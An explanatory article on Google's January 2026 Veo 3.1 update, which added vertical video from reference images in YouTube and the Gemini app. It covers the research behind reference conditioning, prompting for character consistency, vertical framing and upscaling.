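# Veo 3.1's January 2026 update: vertical video from reference images, in YouTube and the Gemini app

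## What Google released on 13 January 2026

Veo is a family of models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, that generate short video clips from a written description, or prompt. Veo 3.1, which Google released in October 2025, makes clips of four, six or eight seconds and generates the sound (speech, effects and background noise) along with the picture. On 13 January 2026 Google updated the model's Ingredients to Video feature, which builds a clip from a prompt and up to three pictures. The feature could now produce vertical video and became available in YouTube's own creation tools for the first time. Google also promised livelier clips and characters with a more consistent appearance, and it added sharper output in its professional tools.

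Reference images matter because a text prompt leaves many details open. "A woman in a green coat walks through a market" fits any number of women, coats and markets, and repeating the prompt will usually produce a different woman. That hardly matters for a single clip, but it matters a great deal for a story told in five clips, where the heroine has to look the same throughout. Identity consistency is the term for how well a character keeps the same appearance within a clip and from one clip to the next.

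Veo 3.1 can use a picture as a first frame or as a reference image. A first frame is the image on which the clip opens, and the model animates onwards from there. If the user also supplies a last frame, Veo fills in the transition. A reference image shows how a person, object or setting should look, and it need not appear in the clip itself. An example in Google's developer guide, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, uses one picture of a glowing anglerfish in dark water and another of a child's pink princess costume on a plain background, with a prompt for a silly cartoon of the fish wearing the costume and waving the wand. To get that clip from a first frame, the user would need a picture of the fish already dressed. With reference images, the model takes the look of things from the pictures and the action from the prompt. Google calls these pictures "ingredients", which gives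 the feature its name. The guide explains both uses under one heading, "Prompting with reference images", which makes them easy to confuse.

### Veo before the update

Google had been bringing Veo to YouTube for over a year by then. In September 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) planned to add the model to Dream Screen, a tool that makes AI backgrounds for YouTube Shorts, the site's short vertical videos. An image model would generate four pictures from a creator's prompt, and Veo would turn the one the creator chose into a six-second background. Google DeepMind also planned to add standalone clips in 2025.

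They arrived with Veo 2 on 13 February 2025 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as Google announced in *Veo 2 is coming to Dream Screen on YouTube Shorts* (2025). The instructions in YouTube's *Imagine it, create it* still had creators type a prompt, pick an image and then make the video. The software generated that image, and the procedure had no step for creators to add a photograph of their own.

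Veo 2 made silent video. Google added sound with Veo 3 in May 2025, and that September YouTube put a version called Veo 3 Fast into Shorts. YouTube's *Unpacking the magic of our new creative tools* (2025) describes Veo 3 Fast as free to use, with output at 480p (480 pixels high in landscape, which is low by current standards). The launch covered the four earlier countries and the United Kingdom.

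In the same month, on 9 September 2025, Google added a 9:16 option to Veo 3 in the Gemini API, the interface through which other companies' programs call Google's models. A 9:16 frame is nine units wide and sixteen high, while ordinary landscape video is 16:9. Vertical output was older than this change, since Google's guide also lists 9:16 for Veo 2, a silent model that had been in the API since April. Google's *Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast*, the post that announced the change, also introduced 1080p output, the usual standard for high-definition video. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* (2025) pointed out that 1080p worked only in landscape, so Veo 3 could not yet produce vertical video at that resolution.

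Veo 3.1 followed on 15 October 2025. Reference images were among the main new features for API users, who could supply up to three per clip, set first and last frames, and extend a finished clip (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025, *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API*). Ingredients to Video already existed in Flow, Google's web tool for making films with its generative models. Its clips there were silent until *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025) announced the addition of sound.

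Li (2025), in *Google announces Veo 3.1 and updates Flow with more controls, tools*, reported that the new model could generate both landscape (16:9) and vertical (9:16) clips from text or a starting image. Clips made from reference images, however, were landscape only. Someone who wanted to make a Short from three pictures of a character could generate a landscape clip and crop it to a vertical strip, losing about two thirds of the picture. Or they could first compose the whole scene as a vertical still and use that as the first frame, which fixed the opening shot in advance.

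### The announcement, item by item

Ricky Wong, a lead product manager at Google DeepMind, announced the update in *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video* (Wong, 2026). He listed improvements to the clips themselves, vertical output, and upscaling to 1080p and 4K. *Enhanced Veo 3.1 capabilities are now available in the Gemini API* (Fortin, 2026), a shorter notice for developers, appeared the same day and is more exact in places.

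Vertical output closed the gap just described. Wong's "for the first time" applies only to Ingredients to Video, since Veo could already make vertical clips from text in 2025. The output is "native", meaning that the model generates the picture in a 9:16 frame rather than cropping it from a landscape one. Fortin added that the vertical mode gives faster results and better composition than cropping. The claim about composition is plausible, since a crop can cut off part of a subject that was placed for a wider frame, but she gave no comparison to support it and no timings to support the claim about speed.

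It is less clear when the Gemini app, Google's consumer AI assistant, got vertical video. Li named the app alongside the developer products when describing vertical output in October. Three months later, Wong listed "portrait mode for Veo in the Gemini app" among the things people could try "starting today". Probably the model could make vertical video in October and the app's users got the option in January.

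Fortin described 4K as new and 1080p as an improved version of something developers already had, whereas Wong's summary makes them sound equally new. In the API's change log, Google (2026) also recorded more support for portrait video "in all resolutions" on 13 January. This matters because Veo 3 had offered 1080p only in landscape. Wong called the process behind the higher resolutions upscaling, in which a model raises the pixel count of a finished clip and generates the extra detail itself. A 4K file from Veo therefore has 4K's pixel count, but Veo did not compose the scene at that size. The pixel count can be checked, but Wong's description of the upscaling as "state-of-the-art" is Google's opinion of its own work.

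Making video from reference images was entirely new to YouTube Shorts and to YouTube Create, YouTube's separate mobile app for editing video. This may well be the largest practical change in the announcement for creators, because it let them use reference images in the app where they already make and publish their videos.

The remaining claims, which Wong put first, concern quality. Wong said clips would be more expressive and have richer dialogue and storytelling, even from short prompts. Characters would look the same as the setting changed, with identity consistency "better than ever". Backgrounds and objects would also stay consistent, so a user could reuse the same room or prop in a later scene. The model would also blend characters, objects, textures and stylized backgrounds into one coherent clip.

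All of these are Google's judgements. Some could be tested, for example by generating the same character fifty times with both the old and new versions and having strangers compare the faces, but Wong's post contains no test, score or failure rate. Several of the claims also repeat older ones. In October, Fortin and colleagues had already credited Veo 3.1 with keeping characters consistent across multiple scenes, and Gallegos and Iljic had described using several references at once to control characters, objects and style. The new claim in January was that the model now did these things better, but Google did not say by how much.

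Google apparently changed the model without changing its name. The code in the October announcement calls "veo-3.1-generate-preview", and Google's guide lists the same name with January 2026 as its latest update. Programs that used the model could carry on as before, but the Gemini API has no separate name for the October version, which makes it hard for developers to compare it with the January one.

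The post also mentioned two existing tools. Google marks every Veo clip with SynthID, an invisible watermark for AI-generated media, and since December 2025 people had been able to upload a video to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. Wong recommended Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model from November 2025, for making the ingredient pictures.

### Which products received what

According to Wong, the updates went to YouTube and the Gemini app, to the video tools Google Vids and Flow, and to developers through Vertex AI and the Gemini API. Google Vids is the video editor in Google's office suite, and Vertex AI is the Google Cloud service through which larger companies use the models. According to a footnote, upscaling to 1080p and 4K is available only in Flow, the Gemini API and Vertex AI.

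| Product | Reference images | Vertical clips from reference images | Upscaling to 1080p and 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Yes, improved | Yes, new | No |
| YouTube Shorts | Yes, for the first time | Yes, new | No |
| YouTube Create | Yes, for the first time | Yes, new | No |
| Flow | Yes, improved; feature older than Veo 3.1 | Yes, new | Yes |
| Google Vids | Yes, improved; feature dates from December 2025 | Yes, new | No |
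| Gemini API | Yes, improved; feature dates from October 2025 | Yes, new | Yes |
| Vertex AI | Yes, improved; feature dates from October 2025 | Yes, new | Yes |

The evidence for vertical clips is slightly weaker for the two YouTube entries than for the others. In his line about YouTube, Wong mentions only the arrival of Ingredients to Video. We can infer that the clips there can be vertical from his general list of products and from his naming Shorts as a use for the new format. It would also be odd to offer the feature only in landscape in an app for vertical video.

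A creator who makes a clip in YouTube Shorts can use reference images and the vertical format but not the upscaling. To publish an upscaled vertical clip, they have to generate it in Flow or one of the developer products and then upload it. Wong did not give the resolution of clips made in Shorts; the last figure YouTube had published, for Veo 3 Fast in September, was 480p.

Google announced the Google Vids update in a separate notice for workplace users, *Ingredients to Video in Veo 3.1 now supports portrait-sized clips* (2026). Google suggests using pictures of a company's premises, products and staff as ingredients for marketing, announcement and explainer videos. Most paid Workspace plans included the feature, as did the consumer subscriptions Google AI Pro and Ultra.

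### Reception in the press

Google and the technology press mildly disagreed about what the main news was. Wong had put expressiveness first. The Gemini app's monthly round-up, *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in January's Gemini Drop* (2026), also presented the update as a way to turn reference photos into videos with richer dialogue and storytelling, and its Veo entry did not mention the vertical format. Reporters mostly focused on that format. Android Authority's *Google updates Veo so videos finally fit phone screens* (2026) called vertical output the main new feature and wrote that Google was "finally catching up" with the demands of Shorts, Reels and TikTok. eWeek's *Google's Veo 3.1 Can Turn Your Photos Into Viral-Ready Videos* (2026) described it as perhaps the most practical addition. In India, Storyboard18's *Google expands Veo 3.1 with vertical video support and YouTube integration*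 gave the link with YouTube as much attention as the vertical format.

The emphasis seems right, since the format was the part a reporter could verify on the day. The coverage was less reliable on details. Android Authority introduced Veo 3.1 as if the model itself were new, three months after its release, and did not mention that Veo could already make vertical clips from text. eWeek reported that 4K was limited to the professional tools but omitted that 1080p was too. It also embellished the consistency claims, writing that a character would look like the same person when moved from a sunny park to a dark office. Neither outlet reported testing the feature, so the coverage provides no independent evidence of its quality.

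Google still offers Veo 3.1 to developers as a preview model. Google Cloud's *Generate videos with Agent Platform* lists both Veo and Gemini Omni Flash as options for customers. Omni Flash belongs to Google's newer family of models that generate and edit video. On the Gemini app's page about video, Google announces that Gemini Omni will replace Veo in the app.

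## Preparing reference images and keeping a character the same

Veo 3.1 generates every frame anew, using the reference image as a guide rather than copying it into the clip. A character's face can therefore drift from the photograph, even when the photograph is good. Well-chosen images and careful wording reduce the drift.

### How a picture steers the model

Veo is a diffusion model, which makes video by removing noise. According to Google's *Veo*, a technical report on Veo 3, encoders compress video and sound into numerical form. During training, a neural network learns to remove random noise from this compressed data. To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a video remains.

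Google has not disclosed how reference images enter this process in Veo 3.1. The technical report does not cover them, and Wong gave no method when he announced the January update. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), the model card for a later variant, refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the architecture. It reports tests with text prompts and with input images, but none with ingredients. Other companies have published systems that do the same job. Veo may work differently, but the problems their researchers ran into are probably common to all such models.

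Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom*, describe a system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Call a clean training video $x_0$ and some random noise $\varepsilon$. The training procedure mixes them in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

The video is clean at $t=0$ and pure noise at $t=1$. During training, the network receives a mixture of video and noise, a caption and the reference pictures, and must estimate $\varepsilon - x_0$, the direction from the video to the noise. The pictures make this easier because they contain information about the video that the noise has hidden. After training, the software starts with pure noise and takes 50 small steps in the opposite direction.

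Phantom encodes each reference picture twice. A variational autoencoder preserves fine detail, such as the pattern on a fabric, and CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, captures more generally what the picture shows. By one measure, resemblance to the reference depends almost entirely on the autoencoder. When Liu and colleagues removed its features, the score fell from 0.523 to 0.302, but removing CLIP's features lowered it only to 0.519. But the autoencoder can also amplify flaws in the picture.

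The network relates the encoded pictures to the video and the text through attention, which calculates how much each piece of the input matters to the others. Phantom divides the video into small windows and attaches the reference features to each one, so the pictures influence the end of the clip as directly as the beginning.

At each of the 50 steps, Phantom also computes the result in three ways: with no guidance ($x^{\varnothing}$), with the pictures alone ($x^{I}$), and with the pictures and the text together ($x^{TI}$). It then combines them:

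$$x = x^{\varnothing} + 3\,(x^{I} - x^{\varnothing}) + 7.5\,(x^{TI} - x^{I})$$

The first bracket is the difference the pictures make, and the second is the further difference the prompt makes. Multiplying each one exaggerates it. If the picture shows a green coat and the prompt mentions a blue one, the last term pushes the coat away from green at every step.

A system like this can also follow its reference pictures too closely. The easiest way to get training examples is to take a frame from a video and train the network to rebuild that video from it, but this teaches the network to copy. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a girl keeps the expression from her reference picture throughout the clip, although the prompt specifies something else. To fix this, they paired each video with a picture of the same subject from a different video. They discarded pairs that looked too alike or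 too different, which left about a million. A network trained on such pairs has to learn to distinguish the person's features from those found only in the photograph.

### Reference image, first frame, or first and last frame

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *VACE*, a system from Alibaba, give the difference between a reference image and a first frame an exact form. VACE takes a row of pictures and a row of masks, where 0 means "keep this" and 1 means "generate this". For a clip of $n$ frames with $l$ reference images, the input is:

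$$F = (r_1, \dots, r_l,\ \underbrace{0, \dots, 0}_{n}) \qquad M = (\underbrace{0, \dots, 0}_{l},\ \underbrace{1, \dots, 1}_{n})$$

The reference images $r_1$ to $r_l$ come before the clip's $n$ blank frames, which the model fills. The software removes the references when it decodes the result. By the same rule, a first frame would take the first of the $n$ places, with a mask of 0, and would stay in the finished video.

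In one version of VACE, extra network blocks process the reference images and add their output to the main model, which stays unchanged. *Adapting VACE for Real-Time Autoregressive Video Diffusion* (2026), which applies the method to models that generate video one chunk at a time, calls these additions "hints". A user can likewise expect a reference image to influence the video without fully determining it.

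| Input | What it fixes | What it leaves free | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference images | The look of a person, object or place | Pose, framing, opening shot and action | A character has to appear in several settings, or the clip combines things that no single picture shows together |
| First frame | The exact opening picture, including pose, layout and light | Everything that happens next, and anything hidden in the picture | A finished photograph or drawing only needs movement, or the opening layout has to be exact |
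| First and last frame | The opening and the ending | The path between them | The clip shows a change or a camera move with a known result |

Google's developer guide has good examples of the two frame-based methods. For a first frame, it uses a picture of tiny surfers in a stone bathroom sink, which Veo sets in motion. The idea depends on the whole picture, so splitting it into ingredients would be of little use. For a pair of frames, the guide uses a ghostly woman on a swing as the first and the same swing empty as the last, with a prompt describing how she fades away in between.

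A first frame is a poor choice when it hides something that the clip later reveals. If a woman stands with her back to the camera and then turns round, the first frame doesn't show her face, so the model has to make one up. A reference image can supply the face even if the clip opens on the back of her head. Liu and colleagues give the hidden face as a reason not to generate a still picture of the character first and then animate it. They also complained of visible flaws in the stills that image models produced, though this may be less of a problem now because image models have improved a good deal since early 2025.

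Veo can also extend an existing clip, which suits a scene that continues without a cut. Fortin and colleagues explained in October 2025 that the new footage continues from the final second of the old clip. This keeps the light and movement continuous, but it has the same weakness, because that second doesn't show the character's face if she has turned away by then.

### Why a character drifts

A front-view photograph of a woman does not show the back of her head, her profile, or the way her face creases when she laughs. If the action calls for any of these, the model fills them in with something plausible. This is usually harmless in a single clip, because the audience has nothing to compare it with, but she will look inconsistent if a second clip fills in the same detail differently. Liu and colleagues found rare animals and niche objects harder to reproduce than familiar subjects, which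 they attributed to gaps in the training data. So an unusual costume or a handmade product probably needs more reference images than a plain jacket does.

Even a vague prompt can make characters look less like their reference images. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, "a girl in casual clothes" on a beach did not look like the reference picture until the prompt specified a white T-shirt and jeans. In another, three family members at a meal were mixed up until the prompt distinguished them by age and clothing, with the woman in black, the girl in white and the old man in a suit. Matching descriptions to pictures in this way, in training as well as in the prompts, raised the success rate with several subjects from 65% to 95%. These figures are for Phantom, so a Veo user who only rewrites the prompt should not expect the same gain.

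Phantom automatically rewrites users' prompts to add such descriptions. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a comparable tool for Veo, in which a language model adds visual description, camera movement and sound to the prompt. This often helps, but if the user hasn't mentioned the colour of a coat, the rewriter might add the wrong one, so it is safer to state the features that matter.

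Veo also starts each separate clip from new noise, with no memory of the others, and Google's guide warns that it does not support prompts that refer to several videos. The user therefore has to supply the pictures and words again for anything that should stay the same in a second clip. A seed is a number that makes the random part of the process slightly more repeatable, but according to the guide it does not guarantee the same result. Google Cloud's *Generate videos from references* recommends reusing a seed with all other settings unchanged, but a new scene requires at least a different prompt.

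A photograph contains no sound, so a character's voice may change from clip to clip even if her face stays the same.

Finally, consistency is harder to maintain within a single clip when the movement is difficult. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) states that complete consistency in complex scenes or complex motion "remains a challenge". The card is older than Veo 3.1, but Google DeepMind's April 2026 card still refers to it for known limitations.

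### Choosing and making the pictures

On its help page for Flow, Google recommends showing people and products against a plain background or as cut-outs with no background. Pictures of places should contain no extra people unless the user wants them in the clip, presumably because the model could otherwise include a bystander from the edge of a café photograph.

Soft, even light is best, since the model may reproduce a hard shadow or the orange of a street lamp as the colour of the character's skin or coat. The face should be sharp and unobstructed. Blur and compression marks are also worth avoiding, since Liu and colleagues found that flaws can be amplified. If the clip will show the character from head to foot, at least one picture should too, or the model will have no reference for details such as the shoes.

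There are three slots to fill, and Google is not quite consistent about what may go in them. Its developer guide and its Google Cloud page both speak of up to three images of a single person, character or product. Fortin and colleagues wrote of "a character, object, or scene", and the guide's own examples combine different things, including a fish and a costume. In practice, both arrangements are open to the user:

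- **One subject in all three slots.** Front, side and back views reduce the guesswork about a face or a product. This suits a clip in which the subject turns round or the camera circles it. The setting then depends on the prompt alone.
- **A person, an object and a setting.** Each gets one picture. This suits a story in which the same room or prop has to return, provided the character mostly faces the camera.

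Generic objects don't need a reference image. Viewers can't tell one lemon from another, so the word "lemon" in the prompt is enough, but a branded mug needs a picture. A picture of a person can also show their clothing, which frees a slot for another image.

An image model such as Nano Banana Pro can make any missing reference images. *A spooky day in the life*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, uses an earlier Nano Banana model and Veo to put a dog called Remy into three office scenes for Halloween. Nano Banana used one photograph of Remy to make pictures of him in different costumes and poses, each on a white background. It also made pictures of a café, a room with beanbags and a gym from text alone, without the dog in them. For each clip, Veo received one picture of Remy, one of a room and a prompt such as "The dog runs into the gym, hops on the treadmill".

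Every picture of Remy in that project came from the same photograph. This approach is worth copying because a side view made from a new description would show a similar dog rather than the same one. It also helps to compare the finished pictures before using them. If the nose is longer in the side view than in the front view, Veo will have conflicting references for the face. According to Google's Flow advice, ingredients blend better when they share a look, so a photograph of a person and a watercolour of a street combine poorly unless the prompt asks for a particular style.

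### Writing the prompt

In Google's sample request for developers, every reference image has the same label, "asset", which doesn't distinguish the heroine from her hat. The prompt has to identify each image, preferably by describing what it visibly shows. For example, "the woman with short grey hair" identifies an image better than "Anna" does.

Google Cloud's *Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform video generation prompt guide* divides a prompt into elements such as subject, action, scene, camera, lighting and sound, and notes that not every prompt needs all of them. With reference images, the division of labour changes a little. The subject needs only enough description to identify it and to rule out a wrong guess. Most of the words can go on what the pictures lack:

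1. **Action.** A clip from reference images lasts eight seconds, which is enough for one main action and perhaps a reaction. "She picks up the letter, reads it and looks out of the window" is already a lot.
2. **Camera.** The guide explains the usual terms. In a medium shot, for example, the frame shows a person from about the waist up, and in a dolly shot the camera itself moves closer or further away. It warns that Veo does not officially support some advanced angles and lenses, so plain instructions are more dependable.
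3. **Dialogue.** The prompt should identify the speaker and give the exact words. Google's developer guide puts them in quotation marks, while the Google Cloud guide uses a colon. The Remy tutorial allowed about 23 words of narration for eight seconds, so a character who also has something to do should get fewer.
4. **Other sound.** Google Cloud recommends separate sentences for audio. Veo 3.1 always produces a soundtrack, and if the prompt is silent on the matter the model will choose one.

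Users can also exclude things with a negative prompt if the product offers one. The Google Cloud guide advises against using phrases like "no walls" or "don't show walls" in the negative prompt.

Short prompts can also work. In an example for Google Vids, Google (2025) asks for a woman holding a mug, then a cut to the company's packaging, "using the provided images". Google Cloud supplies one picture of a vase and asks for a person who carries it in, full of flowers, and puts it on a kitchen table. The particular person and kitchen don't matter here. In a longer story, more of these details have to match from clip to clip, so a short prompt is less likely to be enough.

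### Google's example: the woman in the feather dress

The developer guide includes a fuller example with three reference images, all made with Nano Banana. The first shows a dress with pink and fuchsia feathers, the second a woman with dark hair and brown eyes, and the third a pair of pink, heart-shaped sunglasses. In the generated clip, the woman wears the dress and the sunglasses and walks through a shallow lagoon.

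The prompt starts with the framing, a medium shot at eye level, then describes the woman's hair and eyes, followed by her dress and sunglasses. The guide has a short caption for each of the three pictures, and the prompt repeats them almost word for word. This fits what Liu and colleagues found about descriptions that match the picture. The verb "wears" also matters because the dress picture alone doesn't show that the woman should be wearing it.

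In the prompt, she then walks calmly through clear turquoise water while the long train of her dress floats behind her. The camera pulls back to show more of the scene. The last sentence describes the mood as dreamlike and elegant.

The woman and her outfit take up all three reference slots, so only the text prompt describes the lagoon. That is fine for a single clip, but a second clip in the same place would probably show a different shoreline. Anyone who needed the lagoon twice would have to free a slot for it. One way, similar to the Remy method, is to have Nano Banana combine the woman, dress and sunglasses into a single picture, then add a picture of the empty lagoon. However, the image model may slightly change her face or the feathers when it combines them, and Veo would then reproduce the altered version.

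The train also needs care because the camera move is meant to reveal it, and Veo would have to invent it if the dress picture stopped at the knee. The sunglasses make the task easier by covering the area around the eyes, where a viewer would quickly notice a change. The example shows well how to combine ingredients, but an uncovered face would be a harder test of identity consistency. The prompt specifies no dialogue or sound, so it leaves the soundtrack entirely to Veo.

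### Four shots of one character

Suppose a story about a woman in a green coat who goes out to buy a lemon is told in four eight-second clips, each in a different place. The clips need three pictures of her on a plain background: a full-length front view, a close view of her face turned slightly to one side, and a full-length back view. Nano Banana can make the face and back views from the front view. The clips also need one picture of each place, without people.

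All four prompts use the same description, word for word: "a woman of about fifty with short grey hair, wearing a dark green wool coat with brass buttons and a mustard scarf". Every prompt in which she speaks also includes "in a low, slightly hoarse voice". The style should stay the same too, for instance "realistic, natural light".

| Shot | Reference images | Action and camera | Speech and sound |
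|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tram stop, early morning | Front view, face, tram stop | She looks down the empty street and then at her watch. The camera stays still. | No speech. A tram bell in the distance. |
| 2. Covered market | Front view, face, market | She walks towards the camera, stops and picks up a lemon. The camera moves back ahead of her. | "Just the one, please." Quiet chatter. |
| 3. Stairwell | Back view, face, stairwell | She climbs away from the camera, stops on the landing and looks back. | No speech. Footsteps, then a door closing below. |
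| 4. Kitchen, evening | Front view, face, kitchen | She puts the lemon on the table and sits down in her coat. The camera moves in slowly. | "There. That's everything." A clock ticking. |

The complete prompt for the second shot could read:

> This is a medium shot at eye level in realistic, natural light. A woman of about fifty with short grey hair, wearing a dark green wool coat with brass buttons and a mustard scarf, walks towards the camera between the stalls of the covered market. She stops and picks up one lemon. The camera moves slowly backwards ahead of her. She says in a low, slightly hoarse voice, "Just the one, please." There is quiet market chatter in the background.

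For the fourth shot, the description of the woman, the style and the voice stay the same, and everything else changes. She keeps her coat on in the kitchen because without it the model would have to invent the clothes underneath, and the fixed description would contradict the scene. If the story requires her to take it off, that shot needs a new full-length picture of her and a new description.

The third shot is the hardest because she starts with her back to the camera and then shows her face, so it makes sense to generate it first. If the face is wrong, the user can improve the reference images before spending time on the other three clips.

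This plan uses two pictures of one person and one of a place, a combination not shown in Google's examples. Veo might treat the two pictures as two different women. If a second woman appears at the tram stop, the user can drop the face picture and keep one view of the character and one of the setting, as in the Remy tutorial. For the stairwell, where the choice is between the face and the back of the coat, the face is the better one to keep because a plain green coat seen from behind is far easier to describe in a prompt than a particular person's features.

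Using the original pictures as references for every clip keeps errors from building up. Even a good frame from the finished market scene will already contain small errors, and a kitchen clip made from that frame will add more.

If her voice still changes between the second and fourth shots, a narrator can tell the story instead. The Remy tutorial does this by joining the three clips and laying a single computer-generated narration over the whole film.

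## Framing for a vertical screen and choosing a resolution

Cropping a landscape clip to fit a phone throws away most of the picture. The largest 9:16 strip in a 1920×1080 frame keeps the full height of 1080 pixels, but it is only about 607 pixels wide. Its share of the picture is

$$\frac{607.5 \times 1080}{1920 \times 1080} = \left(\frac{9}{16}\right)^2 \approx 31.6\%$$

Editing software has to enlarge the strip about 1.78 times in each direction to fill a 1080×1920 vertical frame. The enlarged image has more than three times as many pixels, and the software can only estimate the extra ones from their neighbours. At 720p, Veo's default, the strip is 405×720 and has to be enlarged 2.67 times to fill the same frame, while a native vertical clip is 720×1280.

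Wong promised vertical video "without cropping or quality loss". That is a fair claim when compared with enlarging a crop. But he didn't compare Veo's vertical and horizontal output, so the claim doesn't show that Veo renders a scene as well in a tall frame as in a wide one.

### What else a crop loses

A centred strip runs from 34% to 66% of the picture's width. In a two-person shot, the people often stand about a third of the way in from each side, at 33% and 67%, so the crop cuts both down the middle. Moving the strip sideways can't fit them both in, because they are further apart than the strip is wide. An editor can show one person at a time, or shrink the whole picture and leave bars above and below it.

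Movement also makes it harder to crop landscape video to vertical. In a test for *ANON* (2026), a system for repairing the composition of photographs, a stroller crossed a landscape frame and a centred vertical crop lost it. A crop that followed the stroller kept it in view but swung with every step. Cropping can also defeat the purpose of a camera move. If the camera pulls back to reveal a crowd on both sides of a singer, the vertical crop may show little more than extra floor and ceiling.

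Even without these problems, the best crop is partly a matter of taste, because many frames evidently have more than one reasonable crop. *BayesCrop* (Lee, Sureddi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from YouTube and two American universities, used videos in which people had marked the vertical region they considered important. The researchers scored each crop by the area it shared with a viewer's choice, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. A centred crop scored 47.7 on average, and the best program that picked a single crop scored 59.1. The researchers' own program reached 68.4 when it could offer two crops and only the better one counted.

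Viewers may not mind a centred crop as much as these scores suggest. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of cropping longer videos in a test with nine participants and 180 votes. Their own program won 39.4% of the votes, the centred crop 33.3%, and crops chosen by Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, 27.2%. The test did not include native vertical video.

Cropping still makes sense when a creator needs the same shot in landscape and portrait, because generating it separately for each gives two different performances. A 4K landscape clip contains a vertical strip of 1215×2160 pixels, which is more than enough for a 1080×1920 frame, so the creator can plan the action for the middle third and crop afterwards. Google offers advertisers a tool that makes vertical versions of horizontal videos, although *Your guide to YouTube Shorts ads* recommends vertical originals.

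### Composing for 9:16

A setting controls the frame's shape, and Veo uses landscape by default. The prompt then has to describe a shot that suits the shape. In Google's developer guide, the landscape example is a drone shot of a man driving a convertible, and the portrait example is a rainforest waterfall, where the water moves along the long side of the frame.

One main subject is usually enough. A standing person fits a tall frame, but two people side by side have to be small or very close together. It is better to put one behind the other, such as a customer in the foreground and the stallholder facing her across the counter. Likewise, a street that runs away from the camera fits better than a row of shopfronts across the picture.

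Sideways movement needs care because a vertical frame leaves little room for it. A person walking across the scene at the same pace stays in a 9:16 frame for less than a third as long as in a 16:9 frame that shows the same height of the scene. Someone who climbs stairs, walks towards the camera or drops a letter from a balcony stays visible for longer. Suitable camera moves include tilting up or down and moving closer or further away.

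Shorts also covers part of the picture with buttons and text. In Google's *About video ad specs*, YouTube's advertisers can download transparent templates that mark a safe zone for logos, products and captions. Google warns that buttons and other overlays change position with the format, the type of campaign and the screen. For ordinary Shorts, aiCarousels' *Free YouTube Shorts Safe Zone Checker*, from the maker of a design tool, gives margins for a 1080×1920 frame. The last column converts them for 720p:

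| Edge | What covers it | Margin at 1080×1920 | Margin at 720×1280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Search and menu | 154 pixels | 103 pixels |
| Bottom | Channel name, title and sound | 461 pixels | 307 pixels |
| Right | Like, comment, share and other buttons | 173 pixels | 115 pixels |
| Left | Space at the edge | 65 pixels | 43 pixels |

These margins leave only 53% of the frame clear, in an area centred slightly left of the frame's centre and well above it. aiCarousels therefore recommends keeping faces in the upper half. The figures are unofficial and YouTube can move its buttons, so Google's template is a better guide for advertisers.

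The YouTube app may hide more of a vertical video outside the Shorts feed. According to Google's *Use square and vertical video to engage mobile customers*, the player can shrink to a square when someone scrolls through the content below a vertical ad, which crops the top and bottom of the video. If the crop is central, a 1080×1920 video loses 420 pixels at each end, so anything a viewer must see is safest near the middle.

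The last of the four shots in the story about the woman in the green coat shows how this affects a prompt. She puts a lemon on the kitchen table, and in a vertical frame the table could easily end up behind the video's title. The prompt could avoid this as follows:

> The camera looks along a narrow kitchen table at the woman, who stands at the far end with her face in the upper half of the frame. She puts the lemon on the table directly in front of her and sits down. The near end of the table is empty.

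The empty end of the table leaves room for YouTube's text. Veo may not place everything exactly as described, so it is worth laying a safe-zone template over the result before publishing.

### Input pictures of a different shape

A picture whose aspect ratio doesn't match the video's can lose its edges before Veo animates it. For first frames, Google Cloud's *Generate videos from an image* recommends pictures of at least 720p in 16:9 or 9:16. The service may resize other pictures or crop them around the centre. Cropping to 9:16 keeps 75% of the width of a 3:4 portrait photograph, 56% of a square one and 42% of a 4:3 landscape one.

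Developers can also choose between cropping and padding, which adds borders. Padding is the default in Google Cloud's *VideoGenerationModelParams*, a list of settings. Padded this way, a landscape picture would fill less than a third of a vertical frame's height, with borders above and below. Neither result is attractive, so it is simplest to prepare the first frame in 9:16. An image model can add floor and sky to a photograph that is too wide.

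The shape of a reference image matters less because the image doesn't have to fill the opening frame. Vercel, whose software can send requests to Google's video models, notes that the choice between cropping and padding applies only to image-to-video, in which the picture is a frame of the clip. Google has not explained how Veo fits a reference image of an unusual shape, so it makes sense to leave some plain background around the person, especially above the hair and below the shoes, so that a small crop does no harm. For a setting, an upright photograph is probably more useful than a panorama because it shows the floor and ceiling that a tall frame will need.

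### How upscaling adds detail

A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many, and a 4K frame nine times as many. When software upscales from 720p to 4K, a block of nine pixels therefore replaces every original pixel. In the simplest case, shrinking a picture means averaging each block, so the original pixel $p$ relates to the nine new ones by

$$p = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_9}{9}$$

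Upscaling has to recover nine unknown values from $p$, and countless combinations give the same average. A grey pixel could come from nine grey ones or from the edge of a black letter on white paper. Mathematicians call this kind of problem ill-posed, and *Hallucination Score* (2025), a study of invented detail in upscaled images, points out that restoring all the missing detail is therefore infeasible.

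Ordinary enlargement blends neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture look soft. A generative upscaler has learned from many examples what sharp pictures look like, so it can infer a plausible texture for hair, bark or wool. Invented texture is acceptable in a generated clip because there is no original scene to recover. Errors matter when a detail has a correct version, such as the name on a package or the face in a reference image.

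Small text is especially risky. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TGSR*, found that diffusion-based upscalers often distort or invent words in still images. This happens when the small image contains too little evidence of the text, or when the script or typeface is unfamiliar to the model. Their solution is to leave some text blurred, which is a smaller fault than text that is sharp but wrong. A detector marks words that are likely to come out wrong, and the software steers those areas towards a plainer enlargement. Precision in reading the text rose by as much as 17.68 percentage points.

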